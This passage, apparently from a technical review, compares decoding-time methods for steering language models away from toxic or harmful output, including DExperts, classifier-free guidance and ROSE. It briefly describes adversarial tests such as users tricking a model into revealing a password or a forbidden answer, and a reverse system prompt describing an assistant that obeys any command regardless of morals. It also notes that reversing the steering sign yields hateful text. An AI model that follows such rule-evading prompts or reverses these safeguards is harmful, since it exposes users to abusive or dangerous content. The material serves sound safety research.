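This version still produced less toxic text than any of the earlier methods in the table, but perplexity rose to 52.02 and the text became more repetitive. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. Unlike the base model, the anti-expert has learned both toxicity and the style of comment sections, so subtracting it removes both. The non-toxic expert has learned the same style, also from website comments, so in z⁺ − z⁻ the style cancels and mainly the toxicity remains.

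The table shows this for three words with invented probabilities and α = 2. The last two columns give the factor by which each version multiplies the base model's probability before rescaling.

| Word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Factor with both experts | Factor with anti-expert only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honestly | 1% | 4% | 4% | 1 | 1/16 |
| minister | 4% | 1% | 1% | 1 | 16 |
| idiot | 1% | 0.5% | 4% | 1/64 | 1/16 |

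With the anti-expert alone, "honestly" gets the same penalty as "idiot", because both are more common in toxic comments than in the base model's ordinary output. "Minister" gets a large boost merely because commenters seldom use it. With both the expert and the anti-expert, only the score for "idiot" changes.

Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for both versions, which weakens the comparison. The best value for one may be far too strong for the other, and this could explain part of the damage. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tuned α for the anti-expert-only version separately on several models. On GPT-2 XL, α = 1.8 raised perplexity to 69.27, compared with about 17 for the unsteered model. To stay under their perplexity limit, they had to use α = 0.1, the lowest value they tried, which reduced the toxicity probability only from 0.41 to 0.37. So α = 2 was probably too high, but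 on this model a lower value didn't make the method work well. That supports the case for a non-toxic expert, although Lu and colleagues didn't test one.

Liu and colleagues also used their method to control sentiment. They trained one expert on positive film reviews and one on negative reviews, with fewer than 5,000 reviews each. They collected 2,500 sentence openings that GPT-2 had continued in a negative tone 25 times out of 25, and tried to steer the continuations toward a positive tone.

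| Method | Positive continuations, negative prompts | Positive continuations, neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.00% | 50.02% | 29.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 4.43% | 60.72% | 46.00 |
| DExperts, large experts | 36.42% | 94.46% | 45.83 |
| Positive expert writing alone | 43.80% | 79.83% | 64.32 |

Steering negative prompts toward positive text succeeded about eight times as often with both the expert and the anti-expert as with the anti-expert alone. The comparison isn't quite even, because α was 3.2 for the full version and 2.0 for the anti-expert alone. The expert should also matter more here than in detoxification, which only requires avoiding toxic text, because text that avoids negative sentiment may still be neutral rather than positive.

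The positive expert did best on negative prompts when used alone, but it tended to turn every subject toward films, and its perplexity was much higher. Subtracting the negative expert removes much of the film-review style that the positive expert would otherwise add to the text.

Changing the sign of α reverses the steering, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use a method like theirs to generate hateful text.

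### Running time and access to the base model

DExperts runs three models at every step instead of one. On one graphics processor, GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to generate a continuation of 20 tokens. DExperts took 0.186 seconds with small experts, 0.240 with medium and 0.334 with large ones. Liu and colleagues describe this as two to three times the base model's time, though with large experts it is 3.6 times. The relative slowdown should shrink as the base model grows, since small experts seem to be enough.

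The method needs only some of the base model's predictions and no access to its parameters. Liu and colleagues used it to steer Ada, a small version of GPT-3, through OpenAI's API, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. They reweighted those tokens and sampled from them. The toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about as far as with GPT-2.

Self-debiasing is harder to use with a closed model because both predictions it compares come from that model. DExperts gets its contrast from two models that the developer runs, so their full predictions are available. The part of the prediction that is unavailable from a closed base model matters less, since truncation would discard most of it anyway. However, all three models must divide text into the same tokens, because the formula adds the contrast token by token.

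### Later tests on GPT-2

Two papers from 2026 retested DExperts, with very different results. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) used the original experts with GPT-2 Small and generated one continuation per prompt. On part of RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to 0.0%.

This agrees with the original result but doesn't show that DExperts eliminates toxicity. If about 0.5% of continuations remain toxic, as the earlier figures suggest, a sample of a few hundred could easily contain none. Surana and colleagues also lowered α to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty, because the steered text had been repetitive and unnatural. They don't list this penalty among the settings for the unsteered model.

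Surana and colleagues also ran the steered model on ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,000 machine-written statements about minority groups, in which the hateful statements mostly avoid slurs. They found that 1.5% of the continuations scored as toxic. They conclude that the method is brittle against implicit hate, and suggest that the anti-expert saw too little of it in training. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. They give no ToxiGen result for unsteered GPT-2, so the original rate could have been far above 4.2%. They also allowed 30 tokens instead of 20, which gives each continuation more chance to become toxic. Perspective often misses polite hostility, so the true rate may be higher than 1.5%.

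Surana and colleagues reported worse timings than the original paper. Steering made each continuation take ten times as long, 2.0 seconds instead of 0.2. Three models of equal size should take about three times as long as one, so much of the delay probably comes from the implementation. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds, which Surana and colleagues interpret as the method struggling with difficult prompts. But the formula requires the same computation for every token, so continuations with 50% more tokens would take about 3 seconds regardless of difficulty.

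The second test was much less favourable to DExperts. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, ran DExperts and several competing methods on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 of the challenging prompts. They generated three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. The decoder divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a value this low makes the model choose its most likely token almost every time.

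| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| DeStein | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| RAD, strongest setting | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 5.53 |

DeStein shifts the model's internal activations, and RAD uses a small model that scores candidate tokens. TIDE, Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt, scores the resulting text with Perspective and stops once the score is below 0.5. Its near-zero rate is largely a result of that stopping rule.

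DExperts barely changed toxicity or perplexity, which suggests that most of its continuations were close to GPT-2's own. The temperature is a likely reason. Saglam and Kalogerias say that another method, SASA, fails in this setting because nearly all the probability lies on a few tokens and SASA's adjustments are too small to shift it. DExperts is limited further if the decoder applies the temperature before truncation, because the nucleus will then often hold a single token, leaving the experts nothing to reweight. The prompts were also harder than those of Liu and colleagues, who used only non-toxic prompts and a temperature of 1.

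The result limits where the original finding applies but doesn't contradict it. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that low temperatures are common in deployed chat systems and in settings where safety matters. A developer who runs a model at a low temperature can't count on a reduction of three quarters.

### Larger base models

Saglam and Kalogerias also tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, but left DExperts out of those tests because nobody had published suitable experts for the models and they chose not to train any. The need for suitable experts is the main practical obstacle to the method. Its formula works with any language model, but a new tokenizer requires a new pair of experts.

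Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, avoid training by using models that already exist. Alisa Liu is the first author of both this paper and the original one. Meta had released its LLaMA2 models in several sizes, each in a plain version and in a chat version trained to follow instructions and behave safely. In proxy-tuning, the small chat model serves as the expert and the small plain model as the anti-expert, and the difference between them steers a large plain model:

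softmax(z of the large plain model + z of the small chat model − z of the small plain model)

This is the DExperts formula with α = 1. The anti-expert was not specially trained on toxic text, and the method adds every change that chat training made to the small model.

ToxiGen tests whether a model will continue a list of hateful statements. The base LLaMA2 models produced toxic text 70.4% of the time at 13 billion parameters and 67.4% at 70 billion. Proxy-tuning with 7-billion-parameter experts reduced these rates to 0.1% and 0.0%. Meta's own chat models with 13 and 70 billion parameters both scored 0.0%.

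The small chat model also scored 0.0% without any help, so there was no reason to involve a larger model for toxicity alone. The larger model did help with other abilities, such as arithmetic word problems, where the small chat model got 23.0% right and the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model got 32.0%. This was still well below the 51.8% of Meta's large chat model. Averaged over five tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the plain and chat versions of the 70-billion-parameter model.

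It isn't a like-for-like improvement on the original DExperts either. In the published ToxiGen example, the steered model answers the prompt like a chatbot ("I cannot agree with or promote such harmful and discriminatory beliefs") instead of continuing the text in milder words. That response suits an assistant but doesn't help a novelist who wants the next line of a scene.

The same paper shows how little access a closed model may allow. By the time Liu, Han and colleagues worked with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's service revealed only the five most likely tokens, compared with 100 for Ada. It also didn't let them supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue, so they could steer only single-token answers and could not have detoxified whole sentences. With an expert trained on relevant articles, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

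### Turning the contrast into training text

UniDetox uses a toxic model only once, to produce training data for other models. Lu and colleagues made the toxic model by training GPT-2 XL on about 25,000 examples of hate speech. They then had the ordinary GPT-2 XL write 640 short texts, choosing tokens by the difference between its log-probabilities and those of the toxic model. As in DExperts, truncation came first. They dropped every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely one. They then trained other models on these texts. Because the training data is plain text, those models don't need to use the same tokens as GPT-2 XL.

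Lu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why training on 640 harmless texts, mostly written like news reports, makes a model less toxic. Training the toxic model moved its parameters in one direction. When the two models are close, a text's score in the contrast is approximately how far training on that text would move the parameters the opposite way. Choosing texts with high scores therefore means choosing texts that undo the toxic training.

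The UniDetox paper compares its method with the anti-expert-only version of DExperts, which required training a toxic version of each model. The table gives toxicity probabilities on ToxiGen prompts, as scored by Perspective. It shows UniDetox in the stronger of its two settings.

| Model | DExperts strength | Unsteered | DExperts, anti-expert only | UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
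| OPT-6.7B | 1.8 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

DExperts worked on all four models, but unevenly. On Falcon it achieved the lowest toxicity but raised perplexity from 10.69 to 28.71, whereas on LLaMA2 perplexity rose only from 8.56 to 9.91. The right strength also varied widely, so a value that suits one model can work badly on another. Training the four toxic models took 23.5 hours on a fast graphics processor, compared with 2.5 hours for the one toxic model UniDetox needs.

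UniDetox also made LLaMA2's output more repetitive. The score for distinct three-word runs fell from 0.45 to 0.27, compared with 0.41 for DExperts, which partly explains why UniDetox's perplexity was lower than the original model's. Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 41.7% to 36.3%, compared with 39.7% for DExperts. A developer can weaken or switch off DExperts' steering because it leaves the model intact, whereas UniDetox's retraining changes the model for every later use.

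Lu and colleagues also tested anti-expert-only steering on the chat version of LLaMA2, and it still helped, although that model was already less toxic. On prompts about disability, a subject missing from the anti-expert's training data, the toxicity probability fell from 0.26 to below 0.2, measured this time with the Detoxify classifier. Perplexity roughly doubled, but accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. This is evidence that a trained anti-expert can reduce toxicity further after safety training, but LLaMA2 dates from 2023, and later chat models may have less toxicity for it to remove.

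A related method, task arithmetic, changes the model's parameters instead of its predictions. It subtracts a fraction of the change that toxic training made to each parameter, so the edited model runs at its normal speed. In the same experiments, task arithmetic matched DExperts on OPT but had no effect on LLaMA2. A setting that was acceptable for OPT raised Falcon's perplexity to 275.51.

Other recent work tries to avoid using a separate toxic model. *DSCD* (2025) derives the constraint from the generating model itself, and reports an average gain of nearly 12% over its baselines, along with the best fluency. Its tests included the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA2. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleans the training text, then trains GPT-2 XL, OPT, Falcon and LLaMA2 on it, and compares the results with those of contrastive decoding and other methods.

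## Classifier-free guidance with a negative prompt

Classifier-free guidance has the base model predict the next token twice, once from the prompt it should follow and once from a negative prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Like self-debiasing, it gets the two predictions by changing only the prompt, but it combines them as DExperts does, by adding and subtracting log probabilities. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) applied the technique, which comes from image generation, to language models.

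### From images to text

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. They often ignore part of the caption or add objects that nobody asked for. An early remedy, classifier guidance, uses a second model to judge how well a picture x fits the caption c, and favours pictures that fit well:

new P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)^γ

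Here P(x) is the generator's probability for the picture without a caption, P(c | x) is the classifier's estimate, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. The guidance strength γ (gamma) sets the classifier's influence. Strong guidance produced images with better quality scores but less variety.

The classifier is the weak point, because someone has to train it, and *SafeCFG* (2024) notes that this is difficult when captions can be about anything. In 2021, Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans removed the classifier with Bayes' rule:

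P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x)

P(c) is the same for every picture, so it disappears in the rescaling. Putting the rest into the first formula gives:

P(x) · (P(x | c) / P(x))^γ = P(x | c)^γ / P(x)^(γ−1)

or, in logarithms:

log P(x) + γ(log P(x | c) − log P(x))

Both probabilities now come from the generator, which makes one prediction with the caption and one without. The second prediction doesn't have to come from an empty caption. As *SAFREE* (2024) describes, image generators apply a negative prompt by putting it where the empty caption was. For the next word w of a text, the formula becomes:

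log P(w | negative) + γ(log P(w | positive) − log P(w | negative))

At γ = 0 only the negative prediction is left, so the model writes exactly what it was supposed to avoid. At γ = 1 the negative terms cancel and the model follows the positive prompt as usual. Values in between blend the two predictions. Above 1, the result moves past the ordinary prediction, away from the negative one. (With γ = 1 + α, this is the anti-expert-only version of DExperts, with a prompted copy of the base model as the anti-expert.)

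Sanchez and colleagues illustrate the scale with the opening "Today in France," and an empty negative prompt. At γ = 0 the opening has no effect, and the model generates text about chickens laying eggs. At γ = 1.5 it generates text about citizens celebrating Bastille Day.

### Why language models need no extra training

An image generator has to learn to work without a caption, so its developers leave the caption out of some training examples. Language models learn to work without a prompt in ordinary training, because they train on text of limited length that often begins in the middle of a document, and they have to predict words without seeing what came before. Deleting the prompt gives P(w), and replacing it with a negative prompt gives P(w | negative).

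Sanchez and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. This only approximates applying it to a whole text, because the rescaling at each step divides by a sum that varies with the preceding tokens.

The next table shows one step with invented numbers and γ = 3. The positive prompt asks for an enthusiastic answer and the negative prompt for an ordinary one. The exponent of the ratio is γ − 1, so the score is the positive probability times the square of the ratio.

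| Next token | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Ratio | Score before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wow | 4% | 1% | 4 | 0.64 |
| The | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| a stray symbol | 0.001% | 0.00001% | 100 | 0.10 |

"Wow" was a fifth as likely as "The" and is now five times as likely, as intended. But the stray symbol is now almost as likely as "The", although the model gives it a very low probability under either prompt. The formula doesn't prevent this, so a later version added a limit.

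### The chat experiment

Sanchez and colleagues tested negative prompts on GPT4All-J, an early open chat model. Chat models receive a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message. Changing the system prompt often had no effect on the output of small models of that period, and the experiment tested whether guidance would make such changes take effect.

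The negative prompt was the model's default system prompt, which ends with the request to "write an appropriate response". The positive prompt was an edited version, which might ask for "a sad response" instead. Any difference between the two predictions therefore came from the edit, and guidance amplified that difference.

The team wrote 25 system prompts and 46 user messages and drew 1,740 random combinations, including repeats because only 1,150 different pairs are possible. For each combination, the model wrote one ordinary answer and one guided answer, with γ set to a random whole number from 1 to 6. People who didn't know which answer was which then chose the one that followed the system prompt better and the one that suited the user's message better. In total, 71 people cast 611 votes.

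Guidance worked best at γ = 3, where 75% preferred the guided answer for following the system prompt. For relevance to the user's message, 52% preferred the guided answer, so guidance at this strength did not make answers less relevant. Relevance fell from γ = 4 upward, so the description of it as constant in the chart's caption holds only for the lower strengths.

If the votes were spread evenly, each strength received about a hundred. The margin of error on the 75% is then eight or nine points, or somewhat more because many people voted several times. The result still shows a real preference over the ordinary answer, but it doesn't establish that a strength of 3 is better than 2 or 4.

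In one published example, the model is instructed in the system prompt to be enthusiastic, and the user asks about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm used personal data from Facebook to influence an election. With guidance at γ = 5, the answer begins "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" instead of the dry summary the model ordinarily gives.

This experiment did not measure toxicity. The negative prompt described normal behaviour, not unwanted behaviour, and the voters judged tone and relevance. A developer could use the same formula with "write a rude response" as the negative prompt, but the 75% figure does not show how well that would work. The result would depend on how accurately the model's predictions under that prompt represent rude text, and GPT-2 did badly at this when Morabito and colleagues reversed the descriptions in self-debiasing.

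### Costs in computation and variety

Guidance runs the model twice per token, which roughly doubles the computation. Both runs share one copy of the model's parameters, but each keeps its own working memory of the text. Sanchez and colleagues consider the extra computation justified because, across their benchmarks, a guided model did about as well as an unguided one twice its size, which needs about the same computation. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, LLaMA with 7 billion parameters reached 81% at γ = 1.5, compared with 77.9% for Google's PaLM with 540 billion.

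Those gains are in following prompts and answering correctly, so they don't help someone who only wants less toxic text. For that purpose, the fair comparison is with other uses of a second prediction, such as generating two answers and keeping the less toxic one.

Guidance also makes the output less varied. The mean entropy of the next-token prediction was 5.4 without guidance and 4.7 with it. If entropy was measured with natural logarithms, this is equivalent to a drop from about 220 equally likely tokens to about 110.

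The effect appears clearly in code generation. Sanchez and colleagues tested the CodeGen models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks with automatic tests. They used an empty negative prompt and a temperature of 0.2. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes the tests, and pass@100 is the share of tasks solved by at least one of 100 attempts.

| γ | 350 million parameters, pass@1 | 350 million, pass@100 | 2 billion parameters, pass@1 | 2 billion, pass@100 |
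|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% | 29.8% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 28.0% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% | 19.7% | 28.0% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% | 29.2% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% | 20.4% | 28.6% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 24.4% |

A little guidance made a single attempt slightly more likely to pass but reduced the number of tasks solved within 100 attempts. With the smaller model, pass@100 fell from about 36 tasks to 29 as γ rose to 2. Some difficult tasks had a small chance of success without guidance and none with it. The gains in pass@1 are at most 1.4 percentage points, so the evidence for a loss of variety is stronger. The paper's results for a 6-billion-parameter model match those of the 2-billion model in every digit, almost certainly because of a copying mistake, so they don't count as further evidence.

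Strong guidance also hurt reasoning. Two larger models were given arithmetic word problems and wrote out their steps. Weak guidance raised their accuracy, partly because more of the answers were in a usable format, but above γ = 1.5 the steps got worse and accuracy fell.

The best value for chat was γ = 3, but γ = 2 was already harmful for code, probably mostly because of the negative prompts. The chat experiment compared two nearly identical system prompts, so the predictions were close together and even a large γ changed them only a little. An empty prompt removes the whole task description, so the two predictions are far apart. A value of γ that works with one negative prompt can therefore be far too strong with another, and a developer has to tune it again after rewriting the prompt.

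The loss of variety also complicates any toxicity test. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, much as pass@100 is the share of tasks for which at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. If guidance makes the 25 continuations more alike, the toxic ones will cluster on fewer prompts, and toxicity probability will fall even if the overall share of toxic continuations hasn't changed. An experimenter could check for this by also reporting that overall share and by running the same test with a negative prompt unrelated to toxicity.

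### A plausibility threshold

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, dealt with the stray symbols by dropping every token whose probability under the positive prompt was less than one tenth that of the most likely token. UniDetox uses the same cutoff. The rule comes from contrastive decoding, an earlier method that subtracts a small model's prediction from a large one's. In the invented example above, "The" is the most likely token and the cutoff is 2%, so "Wow" stays and the stray symbol is removed.

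As in DExperts, truncation leaves an insult in place if the positive prompt makes it nearly certain. Mu and colleagues tried several thresholds and found modest gains from using one.

They wanted to make chat models obey system prompts more reliably, particularly the rules in them. Their negative prompts left out either the whole system prompt or only the rules. In one test case, the model hosts a guessing game in which the answer is "submarine" and a rule forbids repeating the answer. The user claims that the model can print the answer because an earlier message already contains it. The negative prompt is the same conversation without the rules. If "submarine" has a probability of 10% with the rules and 40% without them, guidance at γ = 1.5 lowers the 10% to 5% before rescaling.

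To reduce toxicity, this design would use a system prompt with a rule against insults and a negative prompt without that rule. Nobody would have to describe insulting text or collect examples of it. But guidance amplifies any effect the rule has, including an unintended one. Rana found that forbidding a word sometimes makes it more likely, and guidance would then make it more likely still.

Mu and colleagues ran five tests:

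- The handwritten part of RealGuardrails, their own benchmark, has 239 cases built on system prompts from real chatbots, and GPT-4o judged the answers. In about half of the cases, the system prompt includes a list of banned words.
- The distractor part has 504 cases that try to draw the model off its task with examples of unrelated work.
- System-RuLES has scenarios such as the guessing game, with users who try to get around the rules.
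- TensorTrust comes from an online game in which people tried to trick a model into revealing a password or granting access without it.
- System-IFEval checks precise instructions about the form of an answer.

They applied guidance to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and to a version they had trained further, partly with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The table gives the share of cases passed. For System-RuLES, the guided figures are the better of the results from the two negative prompts.

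| Test | Llama, γ = 1 | Llama, γ = 1.5 | Further trained, γ = 1 | Further trained, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 51.9% | 54.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 63.3% | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| System-RuLES | 62.3% | 63.5% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| TensorTrust | 55.4% | 59.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| System-IFEval | 66.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

For the original Llama model, the gains on distractors and System-IFEval are large and well outside the margin of error. The other three gains are small enough to be due to chance, at least at this strength. One of them is on the handwritten cases, which include lists of banned words and so come closest to testing whether the method keeps certain language out of an answer.

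The paper's summary of results looks more favourable, partly because it uses the best γ for each test and partly because it starts from lower scores. On System-RuLES, the score rises from 54.9% to 64.0% in the summary, but in the detailed results the model already scores 62.3% at γ = 1, where guidance has no effect, so guidance itself added less than two points. The threshold may account for some of the difference between the two starting scores if it stayed on at γ = 1.

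The same summary compares guidance with double-checking, in which the model rereads its answer and edits it to fit the system prompt better. Guidance scored higher on all five tests, and double-checking made the answers worse on System-RuLES and TensorTrust. The choice of γ favours guidance somewhat, but guidance's lead on the distractors (78.8% to 69.8%) is too large for that to explain.

The further-trained model gained almost nothing from guidance, and without it still beat the original model at every guidance strength. Mu and colleagues suggest that both methods may work because they use negative examples, since DPO also steers a model away from worse answers. If so, a model trained this way has already learned most of what guidance would add. Guidance may therefore do little against toxicity in current chat models, which developers commonly train to avoid abusive answers. However, toxicity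 still fell when Lu and colleagues subtracted a trained anti-expert from the chat version of LLaMA2. Unlike a negative prompt, which can only draw on what the model has already learned, an anti-expert adds information from new examples.

### Tests on toxicity

None of the five tests measures toxicity, but Sanchez and colleagues cite three earlier papers, from 2022 and 2023, that used variations of guidance in specific areas "like toxicity".

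A further test from that period is *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022). Its method puts a positive context before the text in one prediction and a negative context before it in another, then turns the two probabilities of each token into a classifier:

p(wanted | token) = P(token | positive) / (P(token | positive) + P(token | negative))

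A third prediction, made from the text alone, gives each token's ordinary probability. The method multiplies this probability by the classifier's estimate raised to a power ω, which sets the strength of the guidance. This is the original classifier guidance with two prompts in place of a trained classifier.

The formula boosts tokens less than classifier-free guidance does. If a token is equally likely in both contexts, the estimate is 0.5. If it is four times as likely in the positive context, the estimate is 0.8, and at a hundred times it is 0.99. With ω = 1, a token's probability can therefore at most double relative to a neutral token's, while a token that is much more likely in the negative context can lose nearly all its probability. The stray symbol in the earlier example would have gained very little. This suits detoxification, which aims to remove some words rather than promote others.

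The paper tests the method on models of several sizes with several values of ω, and claims better detoxification than any other decoding-time method at the time. This supports the idea that a model can supply both sides of the contrast from prompts alone. However, the paper doesn't test the guidance formula, which raises favoured words without limit. The method also needs three predictions per token instead of two.

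*SafeCFG* reports that in image generation, negative guidance at a constant strength also degrades harmless pictures, so some methods vary the strength. A chat model would have the same problem if the negative prompt changed its predictions on harmless topics, and most requests are harmless.

### Support in software

Like self-debiasing, guidance requires the model's predictions under both prompts at every token, so in practice people can use it only with software they run themselves. Sanchez and colleagues report that two leading open-source projects adopted their method: Hugging Face's Transformers library and llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers.

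Roman S (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance for LLMs Performance Enhancing*, describes the function still available in version 4.47.1 of Transformers, which takes a guidance strength and either an empty or a negative prompt. But the developers of llama.cpp removed their options for the negative prompt and its strength when they rewrote the program's sampling code in *llama : refactor sampling v2 (#9294)*.

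## Reverse system prompts in chat models

ROSE and adversarial contrastive decoding steer a chat model by subtracting what it would predict under a harmful system prompt. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses two written prompts, one safe and one harmful. Adversarial contrastive decoding instead trains both prompts on examples.

In these experiments, the model receives a harmful request, such as one for a threatening letter, and the safe response is usually a refusal. The tests of self-debiasing and DExperts instead counted rude continuations of sentence openings. Polite instructions for a crime count as harmful in the chat experiments, although Perspective would probably give them a low toxicity score, so the results can't be compared with toxicity probabilities.

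### ROSE and its three reverse prompts

At each step the model predicts the next token of its answer twice, once under each system prompt. With z for the logits, ROSE calculates:

softmax(z with the safe prompt − α · z with the reverse prompt)

Suppose that, after a harmful request, "Sure" has a logit of 5 and "Sorry" a logit of 4 under the safe prompt, compared with 7 and 2 under the reverse prompt. With α = 0.5, the scores are 1.5 for "Sure" and 3 for "Sorry". ROSE decodes greedily, so the answer begins with "Sorry". The formula resembles classifier-free guidance with a negative prompt, but it doesn't multiply the first term by 1 + α, and the published algorithm has no truncation.

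The safe prompt is the standard one for Llama 2, which asks for helpful, respectful and honest answers and lists kinds of content to avoid. Zhong and colleagues tried three ways of writing the reverse prompt:

- Random words: ChatGPT replaced the words of the safe prompt with nonsense, so that the model became a "pineapple-scented juggler".
- Opposites: "helpful" became "unhelpful", and harmful content became a requirement.
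- Manual rewriting: a fluent new text described a dishonest assistant that obeys every command regardless of morals or law.

They compared these on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, using two multiple-choice tests. CValues has 1,712 questions in Chinese about responsible behaviour. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as ethics, privacy and mental health. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

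| Prediction subtracted | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (safe prompt only) | 68.8 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| No system prompt | 71.4 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| Random words | 71.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Opposites | 72.1 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Manual rewriting | 72.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

Manual rewriting did best, and Zhong and colleagues used it everywhere else. But on CValues, the juggler prompt produced about four fifths of the same gain, probably because subtracting any prediction made without the safe prompt amplifies the safe prompt's influence, much as classifier-free guidance does. Morabito and colleagues similarly found that random letters did about half as well as a real description in self-debiasing. The harmful meaning of the reverse prompt seems to matter more on SafetyBench, where random words didn't help at all, but even the best prompt added only 0.5 to 1.2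 points there.

The exact wording of the manual prompt made little difference. ChatGPT rewrote it eight times, and every version beat ordinary decoding by a similar amount with Vicuna-7B, another early chat model.

The strength α mattered more. Alpaca's score on CValues rose steadily as α increased from −0.5 to 0.7; a negative α adds the harmful prediction instead of subtracting it. The score was lower at 1.1 because the subtraction had begun to disturb ordinary words. Zhong and colleagues chose 0.7 for multiple-choice tests and 0.5 for written answers. Since they picked 0.7 using CValues itself, the results on that test are probably slightly inflated.

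### Results on harmful requests

Zhong and colleagues tested ten models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, two sizes from each of five families. Alpaca, Vicuna and Chinese-Alpaca had been trained to follow instructions but had no further training for safety. InternLM-chat and Qwen-chat had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer.

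The largest improvements were in written answers to harmful requests. The next table gives the percentage of Alpaca's answers that ChatGPT judged safe. For XSTest, the table gives the percentage of the 200 unsafe requests that the model refused.

| Test and model | Reverse prompt only | Safe prompt only | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA, 7B | 24.0 | 69.0 | 76.5 |
| DangerousQA, 13B | 18.0 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
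| HarmfulQA, 7B | 36.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| HarmfulQA, 13B | 26.4 | 60.3 | 74.3 |
| XSTest, 7B | 63.0 | 76.5 | 88.0 |
| XSTest, 13B | 47.0 | 74.5 | 85.5 |

The gains range from 7.5 points on DangerousQA to 13.98 on HarmfulQA. DangerousQA has only 200 questions, so a 7.5-point gain amounts to 15 answers, but HarmfulQA has 1,960, too many for a 14-point difference to be due to chance. ChatGPT also judged pairs of answers from Alpaca and from Vicuna, and rated ROSE higher on all four tests of written answers.

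The gains were much smaller on multiple-choice tests. The largest gain on CValues was 3.85 points, for Chinese-Alpaca-7B. On SafetyBench, the average gain was 1.06 points for the five smaller models and 1.10 for the five larger ones. Picking a safe answer from a list depends mostly on knowledge, which a change of system prompt can't add. When a model writes its own answer, the first few words often determine whether it refuses, so a modest change in their scores can change the whole reply.

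The written answers were all judged by gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. When comparing pairs of answers, it was instructed to assess how effectively each one refused, so a blunt refusal could beat a thoughtful reply that gave no dangerous help. Such a judge may also respond to apologetic wording rather than to whether the answer is harmful. Zhong and colleagues checked some of its choices against those of GPT-4 and people. On the 200 DangerousQA questions, all three preferred ROSE's answers to Alpaca-7B's ordinary ones by similar margins.

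That makes the direction of the result credible, but the checks concerned which of two answers was better. They don't show that 74.3% of the HarmfulQA answers were really safe, or that the judge is as accurate on subjects outside DangerousQA.

### How much the safe prompt does by itself

With no system prompt, 25% of Alpaca-7B's answers on DangerousQA were safe. The safe prompt raised this to 69%, and ROSE raised it to 76.5%. The prompt therefore accounts for 44 points of the improvement and the subtraction for 7.5. The subtraction also requires a second prediction for every token. On CValues, the prompt added 3.0 points and the subtraction 3.7.

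These figures also help explain why the reverse prompt's content has a limited effect. Alpaca gave safe answers 25% of the time with no system prompt and 24% of the time with the harmful one. It already complied with most harmful requests, so telling it to be harmful changed little.

A developer could also use the extra computation to ask the model to correct itself. Zhong and colleagues tried a method of this kind on Alpaca-7B, along with ordinary contrastive decoding against a much smaller model. ROSE did better than both on the three tests they used.

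### Training the prompts

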